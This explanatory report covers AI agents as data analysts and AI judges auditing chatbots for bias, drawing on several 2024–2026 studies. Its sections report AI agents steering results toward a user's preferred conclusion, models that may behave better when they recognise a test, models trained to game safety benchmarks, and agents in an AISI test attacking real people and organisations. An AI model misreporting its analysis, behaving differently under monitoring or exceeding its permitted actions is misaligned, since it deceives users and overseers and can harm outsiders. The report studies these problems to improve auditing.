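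The two groups produced nearly identical results in the first round, then diverged as they reacted to what they found. For example, two agents with opposing beliefs both saw a small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent treated it as possibly distorted by differences between countries and added controls for them. Each agent also chose to report a final model whose result was closer to its belief than the average result of its models in the last round.

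An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%) after another AI agent had corrected faulty standard errors. Three human experts with doctoral-level training in statistics examined each of 40 reports, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%). The experts often disagreed, so a pass is only moderate evidence of a sound analysis. They also could not detect the search, because they saw only a summary of the chosen model and nothing about the other 99 models.

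### A belief that changed little and an instruction that changed a lot

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same survey and question about immigration, but found that stating a belief in the prompt had almost no effect. They ran Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 20 times each with a neutral prompt, then again with an added sentence that described the agent as a social scientist who believes immigration strongly reduces support for social policies.

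The average estimates hardly moved. The number of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. Changes that small could easily be due to chance.

In further runs, the agents had instructions to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs (90%), up from 10%. Yet the share of its estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that chance could explain. Claude Code had mostly drawn a different conclusion from similar numbers. Codex changed little, supporting the hypothesis in five runs instead of three.

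Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule specifies in advance which results would count as support, for example at least four negative and significant estimates out of six. Such a rule appeared in 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans with the neutral prompt and in eight with the instruction to select.

This can't be the whole explanation, because only 12 runs lacked a rule, so at least six of the 18 that reported support must have had one. With the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule reported support. In one of the later runs, the agent treated the result as support because 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the right direction, without requiring them to be significant. A rule gives little protection if the agent can choose a lenient one or ignore it.

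### Why the two studies disagree

The two experiments look alike, but they differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stated belief | a paragraph, with a reminder in every round | one sentence |
| Comparison | one belief against its opposite | a belief against none |
| Plan | new choices after each round of results | a written plan before any analysis |
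| Estimate that counted | one model chosen from 100 | the average of all models in a run |

Comparing opposite beliefs should produce a larger gap in results than comparing one belief with none. Averaging all the models in a run also hides any tendency to pick a convenient one. But the written plan looks like the most important difference between the studies. Miao's agents diverged only after they had seen some results, and a plan written beforehand removes much of the opportunity to react to them. Alizadeh's agents were also told not to tune their results, and they knew that an earlier study had found no general effect.

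*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the plan explains everything. The paper reports 4,946 analyses run with four language models on three questions, including whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The agents had to estimate a specified quantity but didn't have to commit to a plan. Some prompts told the agent that the hypothesis was probably false and others told it to assume the hypothesis was true, but the difference in results was modest.

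An instruction to search for supporting evidence again had a much larger effect. Depending on the question, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most insistent prompt than with the sceptical one.

Fixing the quantity doesn't explain the modest effect of belief either, because Miao and colleagues still found a gap when they fixed it. The remaining possible explanations are the ten rounds with reminders of the belief, the choice of one model from 100, and differences between the AI models. No study has varied these one at a time. For now, the evidence that instructions steer an agent is stronger than the evidence that beliefs do.

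Bertran and colleagues also had an AI auditor check each run. Unlike Miao's reviewers, it read the full transcript, including code and intermediate results. It rejected 57% of the runs with the most insistent prompt and 23% of those with the neutral one. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between prompts but didn't eliminate them. Reading the full transcript therefore seems to help a reviewer, although these agents were told to search aggressively, which probably made the search easier to spot.

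### An employer who says its pay is fair

A hypothetical employer with 200 men and 200 women asks an agent to measure its pay gap and adds, "We have always paid people fairly." In its first model, the agent controls for job level and experience and finds that women earn 4% less than comparable men. If pay among comparable people has a standard deviation of 15%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the gap is statistically significant.

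Suppose an agent's first model finds a 4% gap. The agent could take this as a sign that the model lacks a control variable, add performance ratings, and get a gap of 2%. If the first model had found a 1% gap, the agent might have stopped there. Adding ratings is defensible, though discrimination may have influenced them. But an agent that looks for missing controls only when the gap is large will tend to report gaps that are too small.

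The employer's remark could also affect the wording of the report. A gap of 2% is not statistically significant here, so the agent could write that it found "no evidence of unfair pay", even though the same data are compatible with a gap of almost 5%.

Most research on steering is about agents that search for an effect, but this employer wants to find none. Finding no effect is easier because a less precise analysis is enough. If the agent splits the workforce into four equal divisions and tests each one separately, the standard error doubles to three percentage points. The 4% pay gap remains, but it is no longer statistically significant in any division.

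An employer might tell an AI agent, "Show that our pay is fair." The closest evidence on how agents handle such requests comes from *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026), which tested 14 AI models on hospital price data invented so that the right answer was known. In the data, mergers eventually raised prices by about 4% on average, and standard methods that average over the whole period after the mergers should find an increase of about 2%. Each model was tested with three requests: to determine the effect of the mergers, to show that prices had risen, and to show that they had not.

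The request to show no increase strongly reduced the estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, then the newest models from their developers. The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt often shifted most. An employer that chose an AI analyst by its accuracy on ordinary tests could therefore get one whose estimates shift easily toward the result a user requests.

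Allen and Peterson counted a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero, so part of the drop may come from changed verdicts rather than changed calculations, as with Claude Code. A user who asks a model to show something may also just want the best case for it. This becomes harmful when the employer publishes the result as an audit.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps staff analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. One user asked the agent for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". The organisation now checks completed sessions for attempts to add exclusions after seeing the results, or to search through outcomes and time periods for a significant result.

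A payroll analyst might ask for reasons to leave out recent hires or an unusual round of bonuses. If the analyst asks only about the people who make the pay gap larger, the result will be biased even if every exclusion is valid.

Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data. Workers' representatives who have a right to see an employer's methodology would have good reason to ask for the prompts too, because an agent told to "measure our pay gap" could produce a different report from the same payroll than one told to "show that our pay is fair".

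### Specification curves

A specification curve shows the results of many analyses at once. The analyst runs a large set of reasonable specifications and plots the estimates from lowest to highest. A grid underneath shows which sample, controls and method produced each estimate.

The curve for the 120 payroll specifications might run from a pay gap of 0.5% to one of 8%. The grid might show that almost every gap below 2% comes from a model that controls for performance ratings. The employer and its critics could then argue about whether the ratings are fair, which is more useful than arguing about which side has the better consultant.

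Miao and colleagues built a curve for the immigration question from 4,392 specifications that had passed the AI review. Immigration appeared to reduce support for welfare in 71% of them and to increase it in the rest. The direction of the effect depended largely on how immigration was measured. Specifications that used the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative results, while those that used recent migration tended to give positive ones.

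They then trained a classifier to predict whether an estimate would be positive or negative, mainly from the analytical choices behind it. Given one positive and one negative result, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time. Someone who learns such a pattern can get the result they want by choosing the measure, without obviously searching for it. A reviewer who knows the pattern can also recognise a convenient choice.

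*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) examines the salaries that language models suggest for matched résumés with different identity cues. It audits the models rather than using them as analysts. It reports gender gaps of 0.98% to 2.82%. The direction of the gap was the same across all 48 specifications, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

The curve's reliability depends on which specifications it includes. An employer could add dozens of nearly identical models that control for job title, so that small gaps look like the consensus. A curve may also combine estimates of different things, such as the gaps in base pay and total pay. Both estimates can be correct, but their average may not measure either gap. Estimates that agree closely can still mislead if every specification includes the same tainted control.

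In Alizadeh's experiment, Claude Code's estimates barely changed when its verdicts reversed, so a specification curve for those runs would have looked almost normal. A reader also has to compare the written conclusion with the curve.

### The m-value

To measure how unusual a reported result is, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for "multiverse value". It is a counterpart to the p-value, which takes one analysis as given and asks how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. The m-value takes the data as given and asks how often other reasonable analyses would produce one:

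m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with the reported result or lower, share with the reported result or higher)

Suppose the employer reports a gap of 0.8%, and three of the 120 specifications give a gap that small or smaller. That is 2.5% of the specifications, which is doubled to allow for extreme results in either direction, giving an m-value of 0.05. A result in the middle of the range would have an m-value close to 1. If the only concern is that the employer picked a low figure, a reviewer can use the 2.5% directly.

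The calculation needs a set of reasonable analyses for comparison. Miao and colleagues generate one with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs, and one with no stated belief.
2. Several agents with each description analyse the data and log every specification they try.
3. A separate AI reviewer discards those with serious errors.
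4. The remaining specifications form the set against which to compare the reported result.

Running the agents on the immigration question cost about $100. The range covering the middle 95% of their estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. If pay data behaved similarly, the margin of error an employer published with its adjusted pay gap would leave out most of the uncertainty.

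Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications from the human teams. If the teams' analyses had been random draws from the agents' set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the teams' statistically significant results, compared with 16.7% among the agents'.

They consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It may also reflect expertise, because human researchers might use good methods that agents seldom try. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that none of the agents' specifications used.

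A low m-value shows that an analysis is unusual, but not that it is wrong. In the earlier example of a company that refused to promote qualified women, women earned 9.5% less than men overall but the same as men within each grade. If 98 of 100 agent-generated specifications controlled for grade, the two that didn't would have an m-value of 0.04. They would look cherry-picked, although they come closer to measuring the effect of discrimination, and the employer's gap of zero would look typical. A court or regulator therefore shouldn't use the m-value alone to clear an employer or to reject a claimant's analysis.

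The result also depends on the agents and prompts that produce the comparison set. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt theirs with Codex, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold, which is reassuring for the immigration question. But different AI models may have learned the same conventions from the same published research, such as controlling for job grade. An employer could also write prompts that favour its preferred controls, so someone else should generate the set.

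### Plans fixed in advance

Researchers often commit to a plan before they see any results, a practice called preregistration. A plan for a pay audit would state the date of the payroll, who is in the sample, the measure of pay, the controls, the method and the decision rule. For example, the employer could commit to including everyone employed on 31 December, controlling for job level and experience, and investigating any gap above 2% whether or not it is statistically significant.

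Agents don't always keep to a plan. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents to carry out the plan exactly as written, with only minor or documented changes. On average, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 models, but its runs produced 53 estimates. Codex produced about as many as planned on average, though individual runs varied widely. Claude Code's extra models may have been useful checks, but they also give an agent, or the person who reads its output, more results to choose from.

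When an analysis is quick and easy to run, researchers can easily write the plan after seeing the result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) discusses this problem in research that uses language models to produce its data or conclusions. Because a released model is always available, a researcher can try many versions of a study, find one that works, and then register it as the plan. The paper's remedy is to register the study for the next model, which the researcher can't yet use.

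The equivalent for a pay audit would be to register a plan for analysing next year's payroll. This would help less than it does with a new language model, because most of the same people will still work for the employer on similar salaries. An employer could search this year's payroll for the specification that gives the smallest pay gap, register it, and probably get a small gap again. It would be safer if the employer agreed the plan with workers' representatives, or if someone who had never seen the payroll wrote it.

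A registered plan can also contain a mistake, such as controlling for job grade when the grades themselves are unfair. Payrolls also contain errors that the plan didn't anticipate, such as a bonus recorded in the wrong month. A sensible analyst would still address these errors, and can publish the results with and without the correction.

Agents have one advantage over human analysts, who rarely record every model they try and discard. Software can log an agent's entire search, so a reviewer can check whether the published pay gap came from the first model or the fiftieth. But an employer could run 50 sessions and hand over the log of only one. An independent body could rule that out only by holding the payroll data and running the agent itself before the employer had analysed the data.

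## AI systems that audit other AI systems for bias

An auditor can test a chatbot for gender bias by sending the same request under a woman's name and a man's name and comparing the answers. A pay auditor can't make the equivalent comparison between what a woman earned and what she would have earned if her employer had thought she was a man. A chatbot answers in text, though, so someone has to decide whether the difference between two answers is harmful. A large audit produces far more answers than people can read, so auditors often give this work to an AI judge.

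### The steps of an audit

The method comes from experiments on employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that they had sent out thousands of fictitious job applications. Those with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha or Jamal.

An automated audit of a chatbot works in much the same way:

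1. Collect or write requests, such as one for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering.
2. Make two versions of each request that differ only in a group signal, such as the user's name.
3. Send both versions to the audited model, preferably several times, because its answers vary even when the request doesn't.
4. Show the AI judge each pair of answers and ask whether the difference fits a harmful stereotype.
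5. Average the scores over all the requests, after subtracting the apparent stereotypes that chance would produce.

The last step, subtraction, keeps the auditor from mistaking random variation for bias. Suppose a chatbot reads "ECE" as education half the time and as engineering half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of the pairs, the woman will get education projects and the man engineering projects, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the answers will be reversed. The auditor subtracts the second rate from the first and gets zero, which is correct.

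### OpenAI's audit of ChatGPT

The best-documented early example is OpenAI's audit of ChatGPT. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the chatbot's answers depended on the user's name. ChatGPT could store names and had one available in about 15% of chats. The researchers sorted 1.1 million requests from paying users into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or a résumé. Six OpenAI models answered the requests with different user names attached, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

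At first the researchers told the judge which answer had gone to which group. The judge then labelled nearly any difference between the answers a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when the researchers swapped the groups, which is a contradiction. They fixed this by hiding the groups and having the judge identify which answer a stereotype would assign to a woman and which to a man, or report that there was no stereotype.

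On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and stayed below 1% for the others. The judge's ratings of answer quality showed no statistically significant difference by gender or race.

These rates are low, but ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. A rate of 0.05% would mean 500 stereotyped pairs in every million. No single user could notice the pattern, because each sees only their own answers.

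### How often the judge agreed with people

Eloundou and colleagues checked the judge by asking crowd workers to rate pairs of answers to publicly available requests. They used 50 pairs for the gender test and ran similar tests for race and two features of style. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the judge's ratings rose and fell exactly with the average human rating, and 0 would mean no relationship.

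| What the judge rated | Correlation with people | Same direction as people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian–white stereotypes | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black–white stereotypes | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic–white stereotypes | 0.34 | 42% |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
| More technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

The second column exaggerates the disagreement, because a rating close to zero can fall on either side of it for trivial reasons. Even so, the judge was a good substitute for people on gender and a poor one on stereotypes about Hispanic users. The audit generally found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender. This may be because ChatGPT treated racial groups more equally, or because the judge missed more of the racial stereotypes that people would have seen.

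People aren't always more reliable than an AI judge. In one pair, both answers listed document software. The AI judge rated the second list as more technical with complete confidence, while people leaned slightly towards the first. An expert might well have chosen the second too. In another pair, both answers corrected a user's grammar. The AI judge rated the first as using simpler language, again with complete confidence, while people split 55 to 45 in favour of the second. The AI judge's mistake there was its confidence, since a reasonable reader could defend either choice.

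The researchers also tried judges from other companies and concluded that these did not agree substantially better with people. That is true for gender, but on Hispanic–white stereotypes, the judgments of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of 0.69 with people's, twice that of GPT-4o. The sample was small, and the best of seven judges on the same pairs will look better than it is, so an auditor would need to confirm the result on new pairs. Choosing a separate judge for each kind of bias would still be sensible.

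### Correcting the count

Suppose an audited model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100, or 1%, are biased. The AI judge catches 80% of the biased answers and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. It flags 278 answers in all, 80 biased and 198 unbiased, so 71% of its flags are wrong. An auditor who published the raw count would report a bias rate of 2.78%, nearly three times the true rate.

An auditor who knows the judge's two error rates can recover the true figure:

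true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example this is (2.78% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or 0.78% ÷ 78%, which equals 1%.

When bias is rare, a small error in the false-flag rate changes the corrected estimate a lot. If the auditor believed the false-flag rate was 2.5% instead of 2%, the formula would give 0.4%, and if the auditor believed it was 1.5%, the formula would give 1.6%. To measure a false-flag rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 3,000 harmless answers. With only 50, there is a 36% chance that they would find no false flags and conclude that the judge never makes them.

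OpenAI's subtraction avoids much of this work. Suppose the example concerns 10,000 pairs of answers and the 198 false flags are split equally between stereotypes and reverse stereotypes. The judge then flags 179 stereotypes and 99 reverse stereotypes, a net rate of 0.8%. The false flags cancel, so only the 20 missed cases distort the result. But if 60% of the false flags were for stereotypes, the net rate would be 1.2%.

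Some audits use an AI judge to score each answer separately, then compare the scores across groups. If the judge makes more mistakes about one group, the audit can show a disparity that doesn't exist. Suppose the audited model gives 10,000 answers about white people and 10,000 about Black people, and 1% of each are demeaning. The judge catches 80% of the demeaning answers in both groups, but it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers about white people and 4% of those about Black people, perhaps because it reacts to any mention of race. It flags 278 answers in the first group and 476 in the second. The audited model appears to demean Black people 71% more often, though it demeans both groups at the same rate.

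Unequal error rates can also hide a real disparity. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers about Black people (2%) were demeaning, but the judge caught only 40% of them. It would flag 80 demeaning answers and, at a false-flag rate of 2%, 196 harmless ones. The total of 276 is almost the same as the 278 for white people, so the audit would miss the disparity. An auditor therefore has to measure the judge's errors within each group, which multiplies the number of answers people must check.

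Some audits don't need a judge. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), researchers at Anthropic had a language model write scenarios in which someone makes a decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's age, gender and race and counted how often Claude 2 answered yes. Eloundou and colleagues convert the result to an advantage of roughly 34% for women. Nobody had to interpret the answers, so this figure contains no judge error, but it does depend on how closely the invented scenarios resemble real decisions.

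### Settings the audit didn't include

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models instructed not to discriminate still made biased hiring decisions when given the kind of detail a real employer would supply. Earlier tests had suggested that such an instruction could remove demographic bias. Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and instructions such as to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. The differences consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, so an auditor who looked only for bias against Black candidates or women would have missed them.

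An audit can miss bias when its prompts leave out details that employers normally include, a problem similar to omitting a variable from a statistical model. Suppose a hiring model shows no gap between groups when the prompt contains only a job title and a résumé, but a gap of six percentage points when the prompt also describes the company. If 80% of employers include a company description, the average gap in real use is 4.8 points, but an audit using only plain prompts would measure no gap.

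The parallel with pay regressions is imperfect because a missing factor can distort a regression's comparison, but not a comparison between two prompts that differ only in a name. The audit's result is therefore right for the setting it tested, but it would be a mistake to assume that it holds in other settings.

The way a chatbot gets a user's name can affect how much bias an audit finds. ChatGPT could learn the name from its stored memory of earlier chats or from a profile the user had written. Across the 66 tasks, Eloundou and colleagues found about twice as many harmful gender stereotypes when the name came from memory, so an auditor who tested only profiles would have reported about half the rate.

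Auditors can use a model to generate a wider range of settings. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, one AI model holds a simulated conversation with the audited model, and another scores the transcript. Petri looks mainly for behaviour such as deception and flattery. An audit for demographic bias would be harder to run this way, because if the first answers to Mary and John differ, the next messages will differ too, and by the fifth message the two conversations may have little in common except their topic. OpenAI used only the first message of each chat for this reason.

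### What identical requests hold constant

Comparing responses to requests that differ only in the name gives something closer to an adjusted gap than to a raw one, because everything else about the request is held constant, including how it is written. If a chatbot gives worse help to people who write in a dialect or in imperfect English, Mary and John will get equally bad answers to the same request written that way, and the audit won't detect this bias.

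Suppose a chatbot gives poor answers to 5% of requests in standard English and 15% of those in non-standard English. If one group of users writes 10% of its requests in non-standard English and another writes 40%, the first group gets poor answers 6% of the time and the second 9%. A test that changes only the user's name would miss this difference because the wording of the request stays the same.

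Eloundou and colleagues cite research by Poole-Dayan and others that found GPT-4 was less accurate for users whose profiles described them as less educated or less proficient in English. They also note that their own method can't capture differences in writing style and topic, among other things.

Controlling for writing style therefore has the same weakness as controlling for job grade. To measure the effect of style, an auditor could compare the quality of answers to real requests from each group, but this requires knowing each user's group, and the comparison will also pick up differences in what people ask for. The auditor can also rewrite the same request in several dialects, which isolates the effect of the wording but requires a careful check that the meaning hasn't changed.

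### Reasons that don't explain the decision

Unlike a regression, a language model can give reasons for its decisions, and an auditor or a judge model might check those reasons for signs of bias. This check can miss bias because the stated reasons may have little to do with what produced the decision. Karvonen and Marks found bias in models' interview rates but could not see it in the models' step-by-step reasoning about candidates.

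Suppose a model screens the same résumé under two names. It accepts one candidate for "strong leadership potential" and rejects the other for "limited leadership experience". A judge that saw one file at a time would pass both decisions, because each reason is plausible on its own. It would have to compare the files to see that leadership experience can't explain the different decisions, since it is the same in both.

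Auditors can make the same mistake when they turn the reasons into numbers. Suppose the hiring model first rates each candidate's suitability, gives women 7.0 and men 7.5 on average for identical résumés, and interviews everyone above 7.2. An analyst who held the ratings constant would find that they explain the whole difference in interviews. But the ratings are themselves biased, so this result would be as uninformative as explaining a pay gap with biased performance ratings.

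But an auditor can check a model's ratings much more easily than a manager's, by submitting the same résumé again under another name.

A model's stated reasons can still reveal discrimination, as when it writes that it rejected a candidate because she might become pregnant. But harmless reasons aren't evidence that the model didn't discriminate.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, describes this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) as one of the main limitations of testing only a finished model.

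In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a routine test of hacking skills when some AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The test had open internet access and some safety filters disabled.

AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) examines why one model, Mythos 5, pursued such an attack. If AISI gave a newer model the same test and saw fewer attacks, the newer model might be safer, or it might only behave better when a situation looks artificial. The lower rate alone couldn't show which explanation was right.

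The incident concerned attacks rather than demographic bias, so it is not evidence that models hide their biases from auditors. But bias tests are unusually easy to recognise, because few real users submit two dozen résumés that are identical except for the names. In the hiring results, the models looked fair in artificial tests and biased in realistic ones. They may have recognised the artificial tests and hidden their biases, but the results also fit a simpler explanation, that a description of a company changes which details of a résumé influence the decision.

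Training that rewards fair answers on well-known bias tests can produce a model that does well on similar tests but no better elsewhere, even if nobody intends this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly argues that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game safety benchmarks. Models might also learn to behave well only where they expect monitoring.

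Auditors can make it less likely that a model recognizes a test by using real requests and changing only the name, as OpenAI did. They can also run the same comparison in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one. If the gap between groups is larger in the realistic version, they should trust that result, whether the difference arose because the model recognized the artificial test or because the realistic version included more detail.

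### When the judge shares the model's errors

A pay regression can reproduce managers' prejudices about women's work through its data, as when it controls for biased ratings, but the equation adds no prejudice of its own. An AI judge, by contrast, may have learned from much the same text as the model it is judging, so it may not flag even that model's worst answers.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how much the mistakes of different language models overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The mistakes also became more similar as models grew more capable, which is undesirable for auditing.

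Using a judge from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the errors of large, accurate models were highly correlated even across companies and designs.

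Most of this evidence comes from questions with a correct answer, and stereotypes may work differently. But the effect on an audit could be serious. In the earlier example, the judge caught 80% of biased answers, a rate the auditor might have estimated using answers from many models. Suppose the judge catches only 40% of this model's biased answers because the two share a blind spot. The judge now flags 40 biased answers and 198 harmless ones. The correction formula still assumes 80%, so it gives a bias rate of 0.5%, half the true figure.

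A second AI judge catches what the first one missed only to the extent that their errors differ. If each judge misses 20% of biased answers and their errors are unrelated, only 4% will go undetected. If the second judge misses half of what the first one missed, 10% will go undetected.

Agreement between AI judges can be misleading. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic had a Claude model score 1,350 pairs of requests that asked for the same task from opposing political viewpoints. It also tried GPT-5 as the judge, and the two models agreed on 92% of the cases they both scored, compared with 85% agreement among human raters. This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on a quirk of one company's model, but weaker evidence that they are right, because two judges that have learned the same assumptions will also agree.

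Human raters can check an AI judge's verdicts, though they have blind spots too. OpenAI balanced its raters by gender when they judged gender stereotypes, and by race when they judged racial ones. Raters should see a random sample of the answers the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Reviewing only the flagged answers can reveal false alarms, but not bias that the judge missed because it shares a blind spot with the model it audits.

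### What an AI auditor can do that a pay auditor can't

Small groups are much less of a problem in an AI audit. An auditor can ask a model for as many answers as the budget allows, whereas an audit of a company with ten women in a job category has data on only those ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between interview rates of 50% and 51%, an auditor needs about 39,000 answers per group, or fewer if the answers come in matched pairs. A language model can produce these quickly and cheaply, but more answers reduce only random error. They don't help if the judge consistently misses a particular kind of bias.

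The auditor can also alter the system and observe what changes. Karvonen and Marks used simple artificial examples to find patterns in models' internal activity that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised those patterns while the models assessed candidates in the realistic settings. The differences in interview rates typically fell below 1% and always below 2.5%, and the models did their other work nearly as well as before.

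Blocking a model from using its internal representation of gender is both a remedy for bias and a test of its cause. If a gender gap disappears when the model can't use that representation, gender was very probably producing it. An employer's nearest equivalent would be to hide everyone's sex from the managers and have them set every salary again.

A developer can also compare a model at different stages of training. Eloundou and colleagues tested four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for preferred answers, and found roughly 3 to 12 times less bias in the finished models. An analyst can't make this kind of comparison with a company's payroll, which results from decades of decisions by many managers and can't be rerun with one manager removed.

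These advantages depend on what the auditor can access. Anyone with an account can send paired requests to a commercial chatbot, whereas outsiders can't run a similar test on a company's payroll. But editing the model's internals requires its weights, and the comparison of training stages requires versions that the developer never released. Outsiders also can't repeat OpenAI's audit on the same requests, because those chats are private.

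### Access and the right to publish

OpenAI chose the requests, supplied the judge and published the results of its own audit. It deserves credit for reporting the judge's weaknesses so fully, but readers had no independent party to rely on. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The assessments they announced concern risks such as deception and sabotage, and none covers demographic bias, but their terms indicate what an independent bias auditor might obtain.

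Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, would get "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. The six evaluators have company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

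A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, have both published their terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | six people | six weeks | six people for four months |
| Access | described as employee-like | a few models, selected internal tests and transcripts | selected models, training data and monitoring records |
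| What the company can hold back | certain sensitive information | non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can disclose | whether redactions affected its findings | whether restrictions affected its conclusions | how redactions affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Unlike the auditors whom employers hire under New York's law, Transluce takes no payment from the company it assesses. But OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The complete report goes to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

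Critics think OpenAI has delivered less than the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge.

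Internal messages could matter a great deal to a bias audit because they might show that staff ran ten tests and published the most flattering one, which no examination of the finished model would reveal. Under its agreement, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the assessors establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, the assessors can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot.

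The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would do less harm in a bias audit, because the public mostly deals with released models. Redactions would be harder to avoid, because the best evidence of bias may be in private chats, which users have a right to keep private. OpenAI used a workable compromise in its 2024 audit, computing totals from private requests and taking its published examples from public ones.

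Timing is another source of influence. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI proposed for assessors in September include time to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay is clearly sensible for a security flaw, since early publication would help attackers. But if the problem is a biased hiring tool, the public might not hear of it until it has been fixed, and the applicants the tool turned away might never learn why. An auditor could address both concerns by publishing dated results from before and after the fix.

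Good review terms have already made some disagreement visible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It also discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and describes the redactions that were important to its conclusions.

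Independent evaluators also need a claim they can check. Cotra argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because they don't yet make structured, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI. Work on demographic bias is more advanced. A developer can state that interview rates for identical résumés differ by less than one percentage point between women and men, in a named version of its model and a specified set of realistic prompts. An outsider with access to that version could then test the claim using résumés and company descriptions that the developer has never seen.
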